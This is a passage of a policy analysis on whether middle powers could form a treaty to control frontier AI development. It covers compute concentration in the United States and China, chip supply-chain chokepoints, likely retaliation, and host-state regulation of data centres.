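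The talks also show that few of the middle powers pushing for a treaty on autonomous weapons are among those seeking control of frontier AI. Of the seven countries that proposed weapons negotiations in October, only Ireland is on the first list of signatories to the September Call on frontier AI. Austria, Mexico and New Zealand, which helped bring about the nuclear ban, are not on it. The governments that want control of frontier AI will therefore need to recruit countries with experience of making treaties or learn to do it themselves. Japan and South Korea, whose technology the coalition needs, were reluctant to accept binding rules even on weapons.

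The weapons talks, though, are mainly about what soldiers may do with a finished system, whereas a frontier AI agreement would regulate how companies develop a commercial technology. References to design and development were cut in September because Russia and the United States would not accept them, even in a non-binding text on weapons. Both countries would presumably resist binding limits on the development of general-purpose models at least as strongly, and the companies would have their own reasons to object.

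In other respects, frontier AI may be easier to regulate than autonomous weapons. An autonomous drone can look exactly like a remotely piloted one, and a software update can turn one into the other, so inspectors would struggle to tell who had broken the rules. Training a frontier model takes a very large data centre, which is hard to hide. Opponents of a treaty would also find it harder to argue that existing international law is enough, because no body of law comparable to the law of armed conflict covers the training of AI models.

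Negotiators of a frontier AI treaty could not avoid the military question entirely, since armed forces use general-purpose models too. The EU's AI Act excludes systems used only for military purposes. A similar exemption would keep the dispute that has stalled talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons out of the treaty, but it would also let a government exempt a dangerous model by developing it for its armed forces.

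## Does the concentration of frontier AI in two countries break the comparison?

Frontier AI is more concentrated than anything the earlier treaties tried to control. More than 50 countries once made landmines and nine have nuclear weapons, but companies from two countries build almost all of the leading AI models. A treaty that only limited its own members would therefore achieve much less than the landmine ban did. It could achieve more if it also controlled something the United States and China need, even if its members had hardly any compute.

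### Where frontier AI is

*Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of estimates from the research group Epoch AI, reports that 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. All other countries combined received about 18%. The American lead is growing, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), which reports that the United States took 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026. Researchers can estimate where AI chips end up from customs records because factories in Taiwan package nearly all of the advanced ones.

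The 18% is also thinly spread. In June, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy wrote in *The Compute Coalition* (2026) that Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together seemed to have less computing power than a single Amazon site in Indiana. They knew of no major AI chip cluster operating in South Korea or Australia.

Counting by owner gives a different result. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter. Chinese companies had just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The remaining 24% or so includes compute owned by other American firms, such as SpaceX and CoreWeave, so not all of it belongs to middle-power companies.

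The two counts differ because companies build abroad. Meta's planned data centre in Alberta, for example, will count as Canadian by territory and American by ownership. China's share is lower by ownership partly because that count leaves out smuggled chips, which Epoch AI thinks could make up a third of Chinese compute. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* attributes rented chips to the cloud company that owns them, so OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all the chips they use, barely appear in it.

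For a treaty, territory matters more than ownership because a government can regulate whatever is on its soil. But as Liu and Turobov (2026) point out in *AI supply chain country report*, neither the location of an activity nor the nationality of the firm behind it is enough to establish government control. A project that is domestic in both respects can still depend on a foreign government. Japan's Noetra project, for example, plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia processors, whose export the United States can restrict.

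Middle powers have an even smaller share of the models. American organisations released 50 notable models in 2025 and Chinese ones 30, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). South Korea had five, while Canada, France and the United Kingdom had one each. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) cites a later count from the South Korean government of 59 American, 35 Chinese and eight South Korean models. "Notable" is a looser term than "frontier", since a model can qualify by being widely cited. The United States and China account for nearly all the computing power used to train frontier models, according to a breakdown Poleg updated in August 2026.

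Five American companies (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX) together used the equivalent of about 6.1 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, according to estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). That is roughly a third of the world's AI compute.

American companies also spend far more. Private investment in AI reached $286 billion in the United States in 2025 and $12.4 billion in China, although the Chinese figure excludes much state money. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX expect to spend up to $828 billion on capital investments in 2026, most of it related to AI (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*). The Chinese company Alibaba plans to invest $53 billion over three years (Brookings, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*), and the EU hopes its programme for large AI data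 centres will attract €30 billion in public and private money.

### Four activities compared

| | Landmines | Nuclear weapons | International crimes | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States with the capability | More than 50 had made mines | Nine | Nearly all, plus many armed groups | Two, with a few others well behind |
| What the parties controlled | A quarter to a half of the world's stockpile | No warheads | Their own territory and citizens | At most 18% of compute, and very little frontier training |
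| Value | Modest military value, little economic value | Very high military value, little economic value | Little for a disciplined army | High military and economic value |
| Substitutes | Available to most armies | Few | Lawful ways of fighting | None that the superpowers accept |
| What the rules restrict | Use, production, stockpiling and transfer | Development, possession and use | Conduct | Mainly development |
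| Can outsiders see a breach? | Use, often; hidden stocks, rarely | Tests, yes; stored warheads, rarely | Often, though proving who gave the order is hard | Large data centres, yes; what they train, no |
| Do private firms do the work? | Some, for governments | Some, for governments | Rarely | Almost entirely |

The AI column assumes a treaty that restricts the development of frontier models. The landmine share is a rough calculation that compares the 55 million mines that parties have destroyed with the 55 million to 160 million that non-parties held, depending on which figure for China is right.

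Frontier AI resembles nuclear weapons in its military value and in how few countries have it. The main difference is that AI companies sell to the public in nearly every country.

### How much self-restraint would achieve

Simple arithmetic shows how much concentration matters. Let *s* be the share of the world's activity that the parties control, *r* the fraction by which they cut it, and *L* the leakage, meaning the share of the restricted activity that moves to non-parties instead of stopping. The net reduction worldwide is:

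*s × r × (1 − L)*

For landmine stockpiles, *s* was between a quarter and a half, *r* was close to 100%, and *L* was close to zero, since there is no sign that non-parties built up their stocks to replace the mines that parties destroyed. The treaty therefore removed between a quarter and a half of the stockpiled mines.

For AI, suppose that every country except the United States and China joined a treaty and halved the AI computing on its territory, and that half of the restricted work moved to the two superpowers. The treaty countries have 18% of the world's AI compute, so the global total would fall by 18% × 50% × 50%, or 4.5%. That total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI. At that rate, growth would cancel the reduction in about two weeks.

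The coalition can achieve a larger reduction if it also controls an input that non-parties need. If withholding that input cuts non-parties' work by a fraction *n*, after they have found whatever substitutes they can, this adds roughly *(1 − s) × n* to the reduction. The compute shares in the first two rows below come from current data, and the other values are illustrative assumptions.

| Coalition | *s* | *r* | *L* | *n* | World reduction |
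|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every country except the superpowers | 18% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 4.5% |
| Countries with half of that compute | 9% | 50% | 50% | 0 | About 2% |
| The same countries, if work moves easily | 9% | 50% | 90% | 0 | About 0.5% |
| The same countries, withholding an input | 9% | 50% | 50% | 10% | About 11% |
| Countries with almost no compute, withholding an input | 1% | 50% | 50% | 10% | About 10% |

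The last two results are almost the same, although one coalition has nine times as much compute as the other. Once a coalition can create a shortage, its own compute barely affects the total.

Even the first row is too favorable to a treaty based on self-restraint, because it assumes that India, Malaysia and the Gulf states all join and it counts computers that run finished models for ordinary users. If the treaty restricted only the training of frontier models, *s* would be close to zero.

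Leakage could also be high. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy built a financial model of data centres and found that speed matters more to companies than electricity prices or tax breaks. A one-year delay would cost a 100-megawatt data centre in the United States more than $500 million over its life. If a treaty slowed approvals by that much, companies would have a strong reason to build elsewhere. The United States could not absorb all of the work at once, because it lacks grid capacity and has its own permit delays and local opposition. But Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy rank the United Arab Emirates alongside the United States at the top of their list of places to build. The Emirates signed the September Call on frontier AI, but if they stayed out of a treaty, they would be an obvious place for the work to go.

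### The case that the precedents do not apply

The landmine ban covered many of the countries that made and laid mines, including Britain and France, so it changed behaviour from the day it took effect. A ban on developing frontier models would at first apply to almost none of their developers, and the nuclear ban began in the same position.

The danger from AI also crosses borders in a way that the danger from landmines does not. If an AI system could help someone make a pathogen, or escape its developers' control, a model trained in Texas would endanger Norway as much as one trained in Oslo. Members of an AI treaty would bear the burden of restraint, but their restraint alone would not make them much safer.

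The third problem is that the United States and China each fear the other will pull ahead in AI, whereas a race with China over mines was not what kept the United States out of the Mine Ban Treaty. Anthropic, whose chief executive asked the Security Council in September for narrow global agreements, has also urged American policymakers to lock in their lead by tightening controls on Chinese access to compute. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy argue that a race led by authoritarian governments would make catastrophic accidents more likely, because such governments tend to hide failures. American export controls already cut China off from the best chips, so it has reason to suspect that any new limit would make its disadvantage permanent.

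The best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7% in March 2026, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index*. The United States has a much larger lead in computing power, with about seven times as much as China. An American government could use this advantage to slow down a little without falling behind, but it will not believe this if it looks only at the models.

A middle-power treaty could make this fear worse. American companies often build data centres abroad, while most Chinese-owned chips are probably in China. Limits on computing in Canada or Finland would therefore mainly affect American companies, and the US government could argue with some justification that the treaty helped China.

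These arguments rule out simply copying the landmine ban. They are weaker against a treaty that restricts supplies, because a shortage does not depend on the superpowers' goodwill. If it slowed both equally, neither would need to worry that restraint had let the other get ahead. But that would be hard to arrange because China already lacks much of the equipment that American chip designers rely on.

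### Would a few large targets be easier to watch?

One reply is that concentration helps inspectors, who would have to watch a few dozen giant data centres instead of minefields in 60 countries. This argument has some merit. Researchers outside China have already estimated that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, which Epoch AI calls the world's largest.

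Individual chips are much harder to follow. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents of computing power were smuggled into China through 2025, a wide range for something governments were trying to stop. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Developers are also becoming more secretive about what happens inside their data centres. Of the 95 notable models released in 2025, 80 came without training code.

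Outsiders can probably find the largest sites, but they would need access to learn what developers are training there. Finding a site also does not give anyone the power to close it, just as seismologists detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests but could not prevent any of them.

### Do open-weight models spread the activity?

Another reply is that frontier AI will not stay concentrated. Chinese developers publish the weights (the numerical values that make a model work) of models close to the frontier, so anyone with suitable computers can download and run them. Bresnick (2026) reports in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that even data centres full of American chips now run Chinese models. As capable models run in more countries, more governments have something to regulate.

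This is a good argument for a treaty on how people use AI. It does little to support a treaty on development, because a country that downloads a finished model does not gain the ability to train the next one. Downloadable models also make leakage worse, because a company that cannot legally buy one model can download another, and no government can recall the copies. If such a model turns out to be dangerous, stopping it would have been useful only before its release, when the developer in China or the United States still had the only copy.

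### Do AI companies depend on other countries?

The most convincing reply is that frontier companies are concentrated in two countries but depend on many others for customers, staff and parts.

AI companies certainly need customers. OpenAI serves around a billion people worldwide, and both the AI companies and their suppliers are spending faster than they earn. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that of the five companies planning to invest up to $828 billion, all except Microsoft invested more in the third quarter of 2026 than their operations generated in cash. Losing European or Japanese buyers would hurt these companies more now than when they could pay for everything out of profits. Brookings accepts that access to the European market has changed how large American technology companies behave. But a coalition that shut out the best models would also hurt its own hospitals, manufacturers and software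 firms, so setting conditions on their sale would be more credible than banning them.

The coalition gets very little power from the AI workers its members supply. The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, yet American companies still lead. Democratic governments could also hardly forbid engineers to emigrate.

European, Japanese and South Korean companies supply lithography machines, memory chips, wafers and other materials that the American industry needs. China's experience suggests that lacking even one of these parts can matter a lot. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that this figure could be around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory chips. Brookings warns middle powers against using their position in the supply chain as a weapon, because that would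 invite a confrontation with Washington. The warning is sensible, but it implies that middle powers have enough leverage to provoke a confrontation.

This changes which governments the coalition most needs. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea have little of the world's AI compute, and two of the three were missing from the September Call. But a treaty among those three could affect American and Chinese development more than a treaty among 30 willing governments with nothing to withhold.

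## What could a coalition withhold from the United States and China?

A coalition could withhold the machines, memory and materials needed to make AI chips, or it could restrict AI companies' access to its customers. Withholding supplies would put more pressure on the United States and China. If South Korea alone stopped exporting its most advanced memory, production of AI hardware would probably fall by more than half within months. But no middle power has used its place in the chip supply chain against the United States, and middle powers imposed their main restrictions on China at Washington's urging.

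### The chokepoints

Several countries help make each AI chip. Nvidia designs its processors in California. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them with Dutch machines, German mirrors and Japanese chemicals, then packages them beside stacks of memory that come mostly from South Korea. Each of these products is a chokepoint, something the supply chain needs and very few suppliers can provide. Production stops if any one is missing, so a coalition would not have to control them all.

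The times in this table are rough estimates for a complete cut-off.

| Product | Main supplier outside the superpowers | Share of world supply | When a cut-off would bite | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most advanced lithography machines | ASML, Netherlands | 100% | One to two years; months if servicing stops too | About ten years |
| Mirrors for those machines | Zeiss, Germany | 100% | Months, through ASML's production | About ten years |
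| Photoresist, a light-sensitive coating | Several Japanese firms | About 90% | Months | Two to three years |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK hynix and Samsung, South Korea | 83% of revenue | Weeks to months | Three years or more |
| Most advanced processors | TSMC, Taiwan | About 90% | Weeks | Five years or more |

ASML's most advanced machines print circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and no other company sells them. Both TSMC and the American chipmaker Intel rely on them (Lahiri, 2026, *ASML's Latest EUV Breakthrough Puts Would-Be Rivals Further Behind*). Almost every material absorbs EUV light, so the machines need mirrors with more than 100 layers, which ASML developed with the German company Zeiss (ASML, *Our business strategy*). By the end of 2025, ASML had lent Zeiss €1.9 billion, largely to expand Zeiss's factories. According to longform.social, a website that analysed ASML's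 annual report, ASML considers a second supplier economically unfeasible. Germany could therefore stop production of the machines even if the Netherlands wanted to continue.

A competitor would need years to catch up with ASML. ASML's first prototype, in 2010, produced one watt of EUV light, and chipmakers did not use the technology in mass production until about 2019. China reportedly has its own prototype and hopes to make working chips with it by 2028.

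An embargo on new machines would work slowly, because chipmakers could go on using the ones they have. It would also affect South Korea and Taiwan before the United States. South Korean customers account for 25% of ASML's sales and Taiwanese customers for 22%, while only 12% of its machines go to the United States, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects USD71 billion in revenue by 2030*. To slow American AI, the Netherlands would have to cut off TSMC, SK hynix and Samsung, or make them promise not to supply certain data centres. The promise would be more useful, since it would not disrupt the supply of chips for phones and cars.

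A coalition could apply pressure more directly by withholding memory. High-bandwidth memory is a stack of chips that sits next to the processor and feeds it data. In the second quarter of 2026, SK hynix earned 50% of the revenue from it, Samsung 33%, and the American company Micron 18%, according to *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix* (Jie, 2026). Micron could not quickly replace the other two companies' supply, because a new memory factory takes two or three years to build and the market is already tight. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* shows that revenue from DRAM, the broader class of memory, was nearly five times as high as a year earlier. Micron has also made most of its memory in Japan and Taiwan, whose governments could regulate it.

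The world's AI compute is growing 3.3-fold a year, so a year without new AI chips would leave the total at about 30% (1 ÷ 3.3) of what it would otherwise have been. If Micron's share of the memory still allowed 18% of the new chips to be made, the total would be about 43%. Both are far larger cuts than the 10% in the illustrative table above. Most of the loss would fall on the United States, since American rules already bar sales of this memory to China. China is also building up a domestic supplier, CXMT, whose share of the DRAM market rose from 4% to 10% in a year.

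Besides photoresist, Japanese firms make about half of the world's silicon wafers and around 90% of the machines that coat wafers and develop the pattern. Photoresist spoils within months, so chipmakers cannot store much of it. Japan applied mild pressure of this kind in July 2019, when it tightened licensing for three chipmaking chemicals during a dispute with South Korea over wartime forced labour. Korean factories kept running, partly because Japan still approved licences. But Seoul paid for domestic substitutes, and Japanese makers of hydrogen fluoride, one of the three chemicals, lost much of their Korean business, which suggests that merely threatening to cut off supply may lead customers to replace it.

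Taiwan could cause the most sudden shortage, but it may be unable to join a treaty. China claims the island, only about a dozen states recognise it, and it is not a UN member. The coalition could include Taiwan without calling it a state. The World Trade Organization admitted it as a "separate customs territory", and a Pacific fisheries convention let it take part as a "fishing entity". China would object to either approach, and some members might want to avoid the dispute. Taiwan could instead adopt matching rules under its own law, as it did in 2025 when it added the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC to its export control list. But because it relies on American weapons, it is the supplier least likely to use such rules against the United States.

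### What the superpowers could withhold in return

American technology is in nearly all of these products. ASML makes its EUV light sources in San Diego, and factories in Taiwan and South Korea depend on American equipment and design software. The foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to goods made abroad with US technology. A Dutch or Taiwanese company may therefore need an American licence to sell its own product to a third country. In 2020 the United States applied the rule to chips for Huawei, and TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders.

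Congress may soon extend the rule. The MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill, would give allies 150 days to align their controls on chipmaking equipment for China with US controls. If the allies could not show progress, the Commerce Department would have to control foreign machines that use US software, technology or components, according to Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that on 3 December 2026 the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to attach three export-control bills to the annual defence bill. The MATCH Act appears to be one of them.

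The rule can block sales, such as ASML's to China, but it cannot make SK hynix supply Nvidia. The United States could retaliate by denying parts and software to Korean factories, but that would prolong the shortage it was trying to end.

Washington would therefore be more likely to retaliate elsewhere. Brookings expects that even a cautious middle-power effort could lead to licence conditions on AI processors, tighter terms in cloud contracts or the use of an American trade law that covers semiconductors. The United States can also cut off access to AI models. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most advanced models. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the order.

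China could retaliate mainly by restricting exports of critical minerals. It refines about 90% of the world's rare earths and nearly all of its gallium, which chipmakers and equipment makers need. Mark Bromley and Giovanna Maletta of SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, describe how China has used controls on such minerals against the United States, and against Japan after its prime minister's remarks about Taiwan. China also restricted exports to some European companies, citing their arms sales to Taiwan.

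China can respond quickly, as the Netherlands learned in 2025. In September the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, and within weeks carmakers around the world warned of shortages. In November the Dutch government suspended the order that gave it control.

Bromley and Maletta urge middle powers not to copy this behaviour. They point out that export controls traditionally apply to every buyer and aim to prevent dangerous uses, and that using them as punishment weakens the system that limits the spread of weapons. A coalition could partly meet this objection by applying the same safety conditions to every customer, including its own companies, instead of naming the United States and China, but it would still be using controls to change what other governments do.

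### Who has directed the controls so far

The main test of Dutch and Japanese leverage took place under American direction. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced chip technology to China. The Netherlands and Japan agreed to similar limits in January 2023 but held no press conference and issued no joint statement, according to *The power of control*, a study by the European Council on Foreign Relations. The Dutch prime minister said only that the talks had been going on for a long time. Both countries introduced new licensing rules later that year.

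The Dutch limits covered some older machines that use deep ultraviolet light. ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China, partly because the United States lobbied the Dutch government to block the first one. China threatened retaliation over the 2023 deal, but its initial response to the Netherlands was cautious. The controls show that two middle powers can deny technology to a superpower when the other superpower supports them.

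The Netherlands has recently begun to resist. Its foreign ministry called the MATCH Act's reach "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*), and its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, said the country "will not be dictated to" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). At the start of December, the Dutch parliament wrote to Congress, warning that the restrictions could damage the technological lead they were meant to protect (The Hague Insider, 2026, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*). If the bill passes, the government plans to consider countermeasures with the EU and to ask Washington not to enforce it, according to *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026).

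The Dutch are defending each country's right to set its own export rules, which helps a coalition because an AI agreement would depend on that right. But they are defending it to sell more machines. ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 sales to come from China, and its finance chief argues that restrictions only make Chinese rivals build their own tools faster. A government that finds it hard to give up those sales would find it much harder to restrict sales to Taiwan, South Korea and the United States as well.

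### A plan for escalating penalties

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* gives the most detailed plan for using these levers. The paper predicts that the superpowers will race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in almost every field. The race would end with one country dominating the rest, humanity losing control of AI, or a major war. A middle power acting alone could do little to stop it. Denying supplies might delay the superpowers, but the paper argues that they would probably build domestic supply chains within a few years.

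In late 2025 the same authors proposed an agreement that middle powers could start without either superpower. Members would stop exporting AI-related hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of AI services from them. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly restricts trade with non-members in certain chemicals, and the Montreal Protocol does so for chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The agreement would take effect once its signatories accounted for at least 20% of the world's economy and 20% of its population.

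The penalties would grow with the danger. If a non-member pursued research beyond an agreed red line, members would tighten their export controls. Further breaches would lead to targeted sanctions, then a broad embargo and finally complete economic isolation. The agreement would specify each penalty in advance, and all members would impose it together, so the target would know what to expect and could not easily blame one government. A country could avoid the penalties by accepting a verification system that stops dangerous AI research everywhere.

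The authors hope that rivalry between the superpowers would eventually give each a reason not to be the last one outside. If the United States joined first, China would face the coalition and the United States together, and the United States would be in the same position if China joined first.

The early steps are plausible, since governments already license chip exports. The last step is hard to believe because the United States and China produce more than 40% of the world's output, and few economies could survive a break with both. A superpower might reasonably expect the coalition to stop well short of a penalty that would ruin its own members.

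In extreme cases, the proposal goes further: members would recognise the most dangerous AI research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack, which would allow them to claim a right of self-defence. The proposal's rationale is that the first country to automate AI research could gain an irreversible lead, so waiting for an actual attack would be too late.

International law gives a coalition little support for using force to stop AI development. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits the use of force, and Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Some governments and lawyers accept force against an attack that is about to happen, but training a model is not an attack, and its developers may intend no harm. When Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to prevent a future threat, the Security Council unanimously condemned it. The Council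 can authorise force, but the United States and China can each veto such a decision.

A treaty could not create that right either. Article 103 of the Charter puts a state's Charter obligations above those in any other agreement, and a treaty that permitted aggression would be void. Another objection is practical, since the data centres belong to countries with nuclear weapons.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, would also allow narrow cyber and military operations against facilities building superintelligence if other methods fail. But the United States and China would lead that coalition, so it would not be threatening either of them.

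### Could Washington pick members off?

Critics of the middle-power plan doubt that a coalition would hold together long enough to impose serious penalties. One reader objected that the United States could pressure members one at a time and make early defection attractive, however evenly they had agreed to share the burden. Amadori, who co-wrote the plan, called this a good point and said there had not been time to address it in the first version. He suggested very heavy penalties for members that left. He also said the coalition would need governments that feared superintelligence, because leaders would be hard to tempt away if they thought that even in the best outcome an American superintelligence would dismantle their state.

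Heavy exit penalties would discourage members from leaving but make cautious governments less willing to join. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht describes the plan as all-in, with "no off-ramps and great rewards for defection", and thinks it would be impossible to sell to such different countries. He accepts that states in the chip supply chain have real leverage but calls using it "economically suicidal".

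Amadori has a better answer in the structure of the supply chain than in exit penalties. Members of an oil cartel sell the same product, so one defector can replace what the others withhold. Dutch machines cannot replace Korean memory, so if the Netherlands gave in and South Korea held firm, the United States would still be short of memory. The weakness is that South Korea would then face American anger and threats alone.

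### Chips in exchange for access

In 2026, Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group in Oxford, proposed a different use for the same chokepoints. He expects American companies to develop superintelligence and fears that middle powers will be left economically and militarily helpless. He wants middle powers to keep supplying the United States with chips and chipmaking equipment, but demand guaranteed access to frontier AI in return. Their companies would get the same commercial terms as American ones, and their armed forces would get comparable access.

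Middle powers need a threat to back up the bargain. Davidson suggests that if the United States refused them access, they should be ready to sell their equipment and chips to China instead, which he admits is far outside current political debate. To make refusal less likely, he suggests they host data centres, invest in AI companies and use so much AI that cutting them off would be expensive. Much later, they might demand "kill switches" that let them destroy American data centres if the United States broke its promise.

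A deal similar to the peaceful half of this bargain already exists. According to Chatham House, the London think tank, the United Arab Emirates used its capital, energy and geopolitical position to gain access to advanced American models and a place in the American data centre network. In exchange, it gave up its hopes of full technological independence.

Guaranteed access is easier to justify to voters than a halt to frontier AI, because members get something in return for their chips. It would also be less likely to provoke Washington, unless the deal extended to China. But supplying the chips would speed up the development that a halt is meant to stop. Davidson thinks stronger middle powers could press the superpowers to slow down, though he warns that alerting them to superintelligence might also make it arrive sooner. A coalition could combine the two plans by supplying chips only to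 developers that accepted independent testing. But promising reliable supplies while threatening a complete embargo would weaken both the promise and the threat.

### Access to customers

Closing the coalition's markets would put pressure mainly on American companies. Chinese developers earn most of their money at home and give many of their models away, so they have less to lose abroad.

AI companies rarely publish their revenue by country, so the coalition's share can only be estimated. Alphabet, Google's parent company, earned about half of its 2024 revenue in the United States, 29% in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and 16% in Asia and the Pacific. Microsoft also earns about half of its revenue in the United States. If frontier AI sales follow a similar pattern, a coalition of the EU, Britain, Norway, Canada, Japan and South Korea might account for a quarter to a third of an American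 developer's revenue. The smaller group that signed the September Call would account for less.

To keep a quarter of its sales, a company would probably pay for safety tests, publish the results and report serious incidents, especially if it could follow one set of rules in every member country. It would be much less willing to stop training a better model, since it could lose customers everywhere if it fell behind its rivals. The EU can already fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover for breaking its AI Act. A fine of that size is enough to encourage compliance but small compared with the rewards of leading the industry.

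Leicht thinks even this modest influence is fading. He says Europe's privacy law spread abroad because officials built it up before many politicians were paying attention. With AI, he argues, politicians are paying attention from the start, and a developer that finds a European rule too burdensome can ask the American government for help. He cites repeated delays in enforcing the AI Act as evidence. But he considers the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models a very effective tool for implementing the Act. Control over market access may therefore be enough to obtain information about frontier models, even if it cannot stop companies from building them.

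## Could host states regulate foreign-owned AI data centres on their soil?

A host state can regulate a foreign-owned data centre on its soil under domestic law and enforce its decisions by cutting off the power. But the countries likely to join a coalition have few large AI data centres in operation, and a company barred from training a model in one of these countries can usually train it at home.

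### The legal basis

International law gives every state wide freedom to regulate what happens on its territory, whoever owns the equipment. But in the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless international law permits it. Norway can therefore send inspectors into a data centre in Narvik, but not into Microsoft's offices near Seattle. The International Criminal Court relies on the same territorial principle, but a host state can enforce its rules through its own police and grid operator.

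A licence would have to cover the company using the chips as well as the site's owner, because users change. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate Norway* (July 2025) announced a project in Narvik that would have 230 megawatts of capacity and 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026. OpenAI never concluded an agreement. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026) reports that Microsoft agreed in April to rent 30,000 chips there from Nscale, a British company, on top of an earlier $6.2 billion commitment. A Norwegian licence based on OpenAI's safety promises would have been out of date before the chips were switched on.

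### Sites running and planned

The best public data come from Epoch AI, which tracks 99 large AI data centres with a combined 15.7 gigawatts (GW) of power for computing. One gigawatt, or 1,000 MW, could supply a mid-sized city. Only two of the 99 sites exceed 1 GW, and both are in the United States.

Possible coalition members plan large data centres but have little capacity running. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Narvik Norway* shows no buildings operating in Narvik in July 2026, and its *Start Campus Sines Data Campus* shows one operating in Portugal. Globaia (2026), which republishes Epoch AI's data, lists a smaller Norwegian site that the American company CoreWeave has used since 2025. Desmarais (2026), in *Dutch data company unveils one of Europe's biggest AI data centre projects*, describes a Finnish site, and Blackridge Research's *Top Upcoming Data Centers in Sweden 2026* lists a Swedish one.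 The largest project is in Abu Dhabi, where Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* gives December 2026 as the expected date for the first two buildings to start operating.

| Site | Owner or user | Running | Planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narvik, Norway | Nscale; probably Microsoft | None in July 2026 | 92 MW by the end of 2026; 230 MW campus |
| Øvrebø, Norway | CoreWeave | 42 MW | No expansion listed |
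| Lappeenranta, Finland | Nebius, a Dutch company | None when announced in March 2026 | Up to 310 MW |
| Strängnäs, Sweden | Brookfield, a Canadian company | None | 300 MW, later 750 MW |
| Sines, Portugal | Nscale; Microsoft | 33 MW | 233 MW in 2027; 1.2 GW by 2030 |
| Abu Dhabi, UAE | Probably G42, an Emirati company; OpenAI | None in November 2025, the latest image | 200 MW in December 2026; 1 GW in January 2028 |

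The two sites known to be running total 75 MW, about 6% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Elsewhere, most of the figures are for announced projects, and many such projects never reach full size. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, lists projects of 3 GW and 1 GW in South Korea and 2.4 GW and 1.2 GW in Canada, and mentions plans for several hundred megawatts in Japan.

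The Abu Dhabi data centre was to be part of a 5 GW campus, but the United Arab Emirates began revising the plan after the Iran war, six people told Reuters (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) reports that a network of smaller, hardened sites would replace the single campus. Epoch AI's projection relies on an image taken before the redesign, so the projected dates may slip.

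These sites provide a small share of their users' compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites forecasts that OpenAI will have 5 to 6 GW by the end of 2026, so 200 MW in Abu Dhabi would be 3% to 4% of its capacity. OpenAI expects a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 GW, the full gigawatt in Abu Dhabi would be about 8%.

Microsoft's share is harder to estimate. Epoch AI's figures imply that Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle together owned the equivalent of about 7 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. If Microsoft had half of these and tripled its stock in 2026, Narvik and Sines together would equal about 3% of that enlarged stock.

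### From a building permit to a stop order

A treaty could require every host to apply the same controls, beginning with a licence before construction. The host has the most influence then, because many developers are still waiting for a grid connection. Finland's data centres use about 285 MW, while its grid operator is processing requests for about 24,000 MW, according to Converge Digest's *Nebius, Microsoft and TikTok drive Finland's AI data center surge*. The government could make a connection conditional on an AI licence. A permit application shows who owns the site, how much power it needs and how many backup generators it will have, but often not who will use the chips. The licence should therefore require the operator to name every large tenant and report any change.

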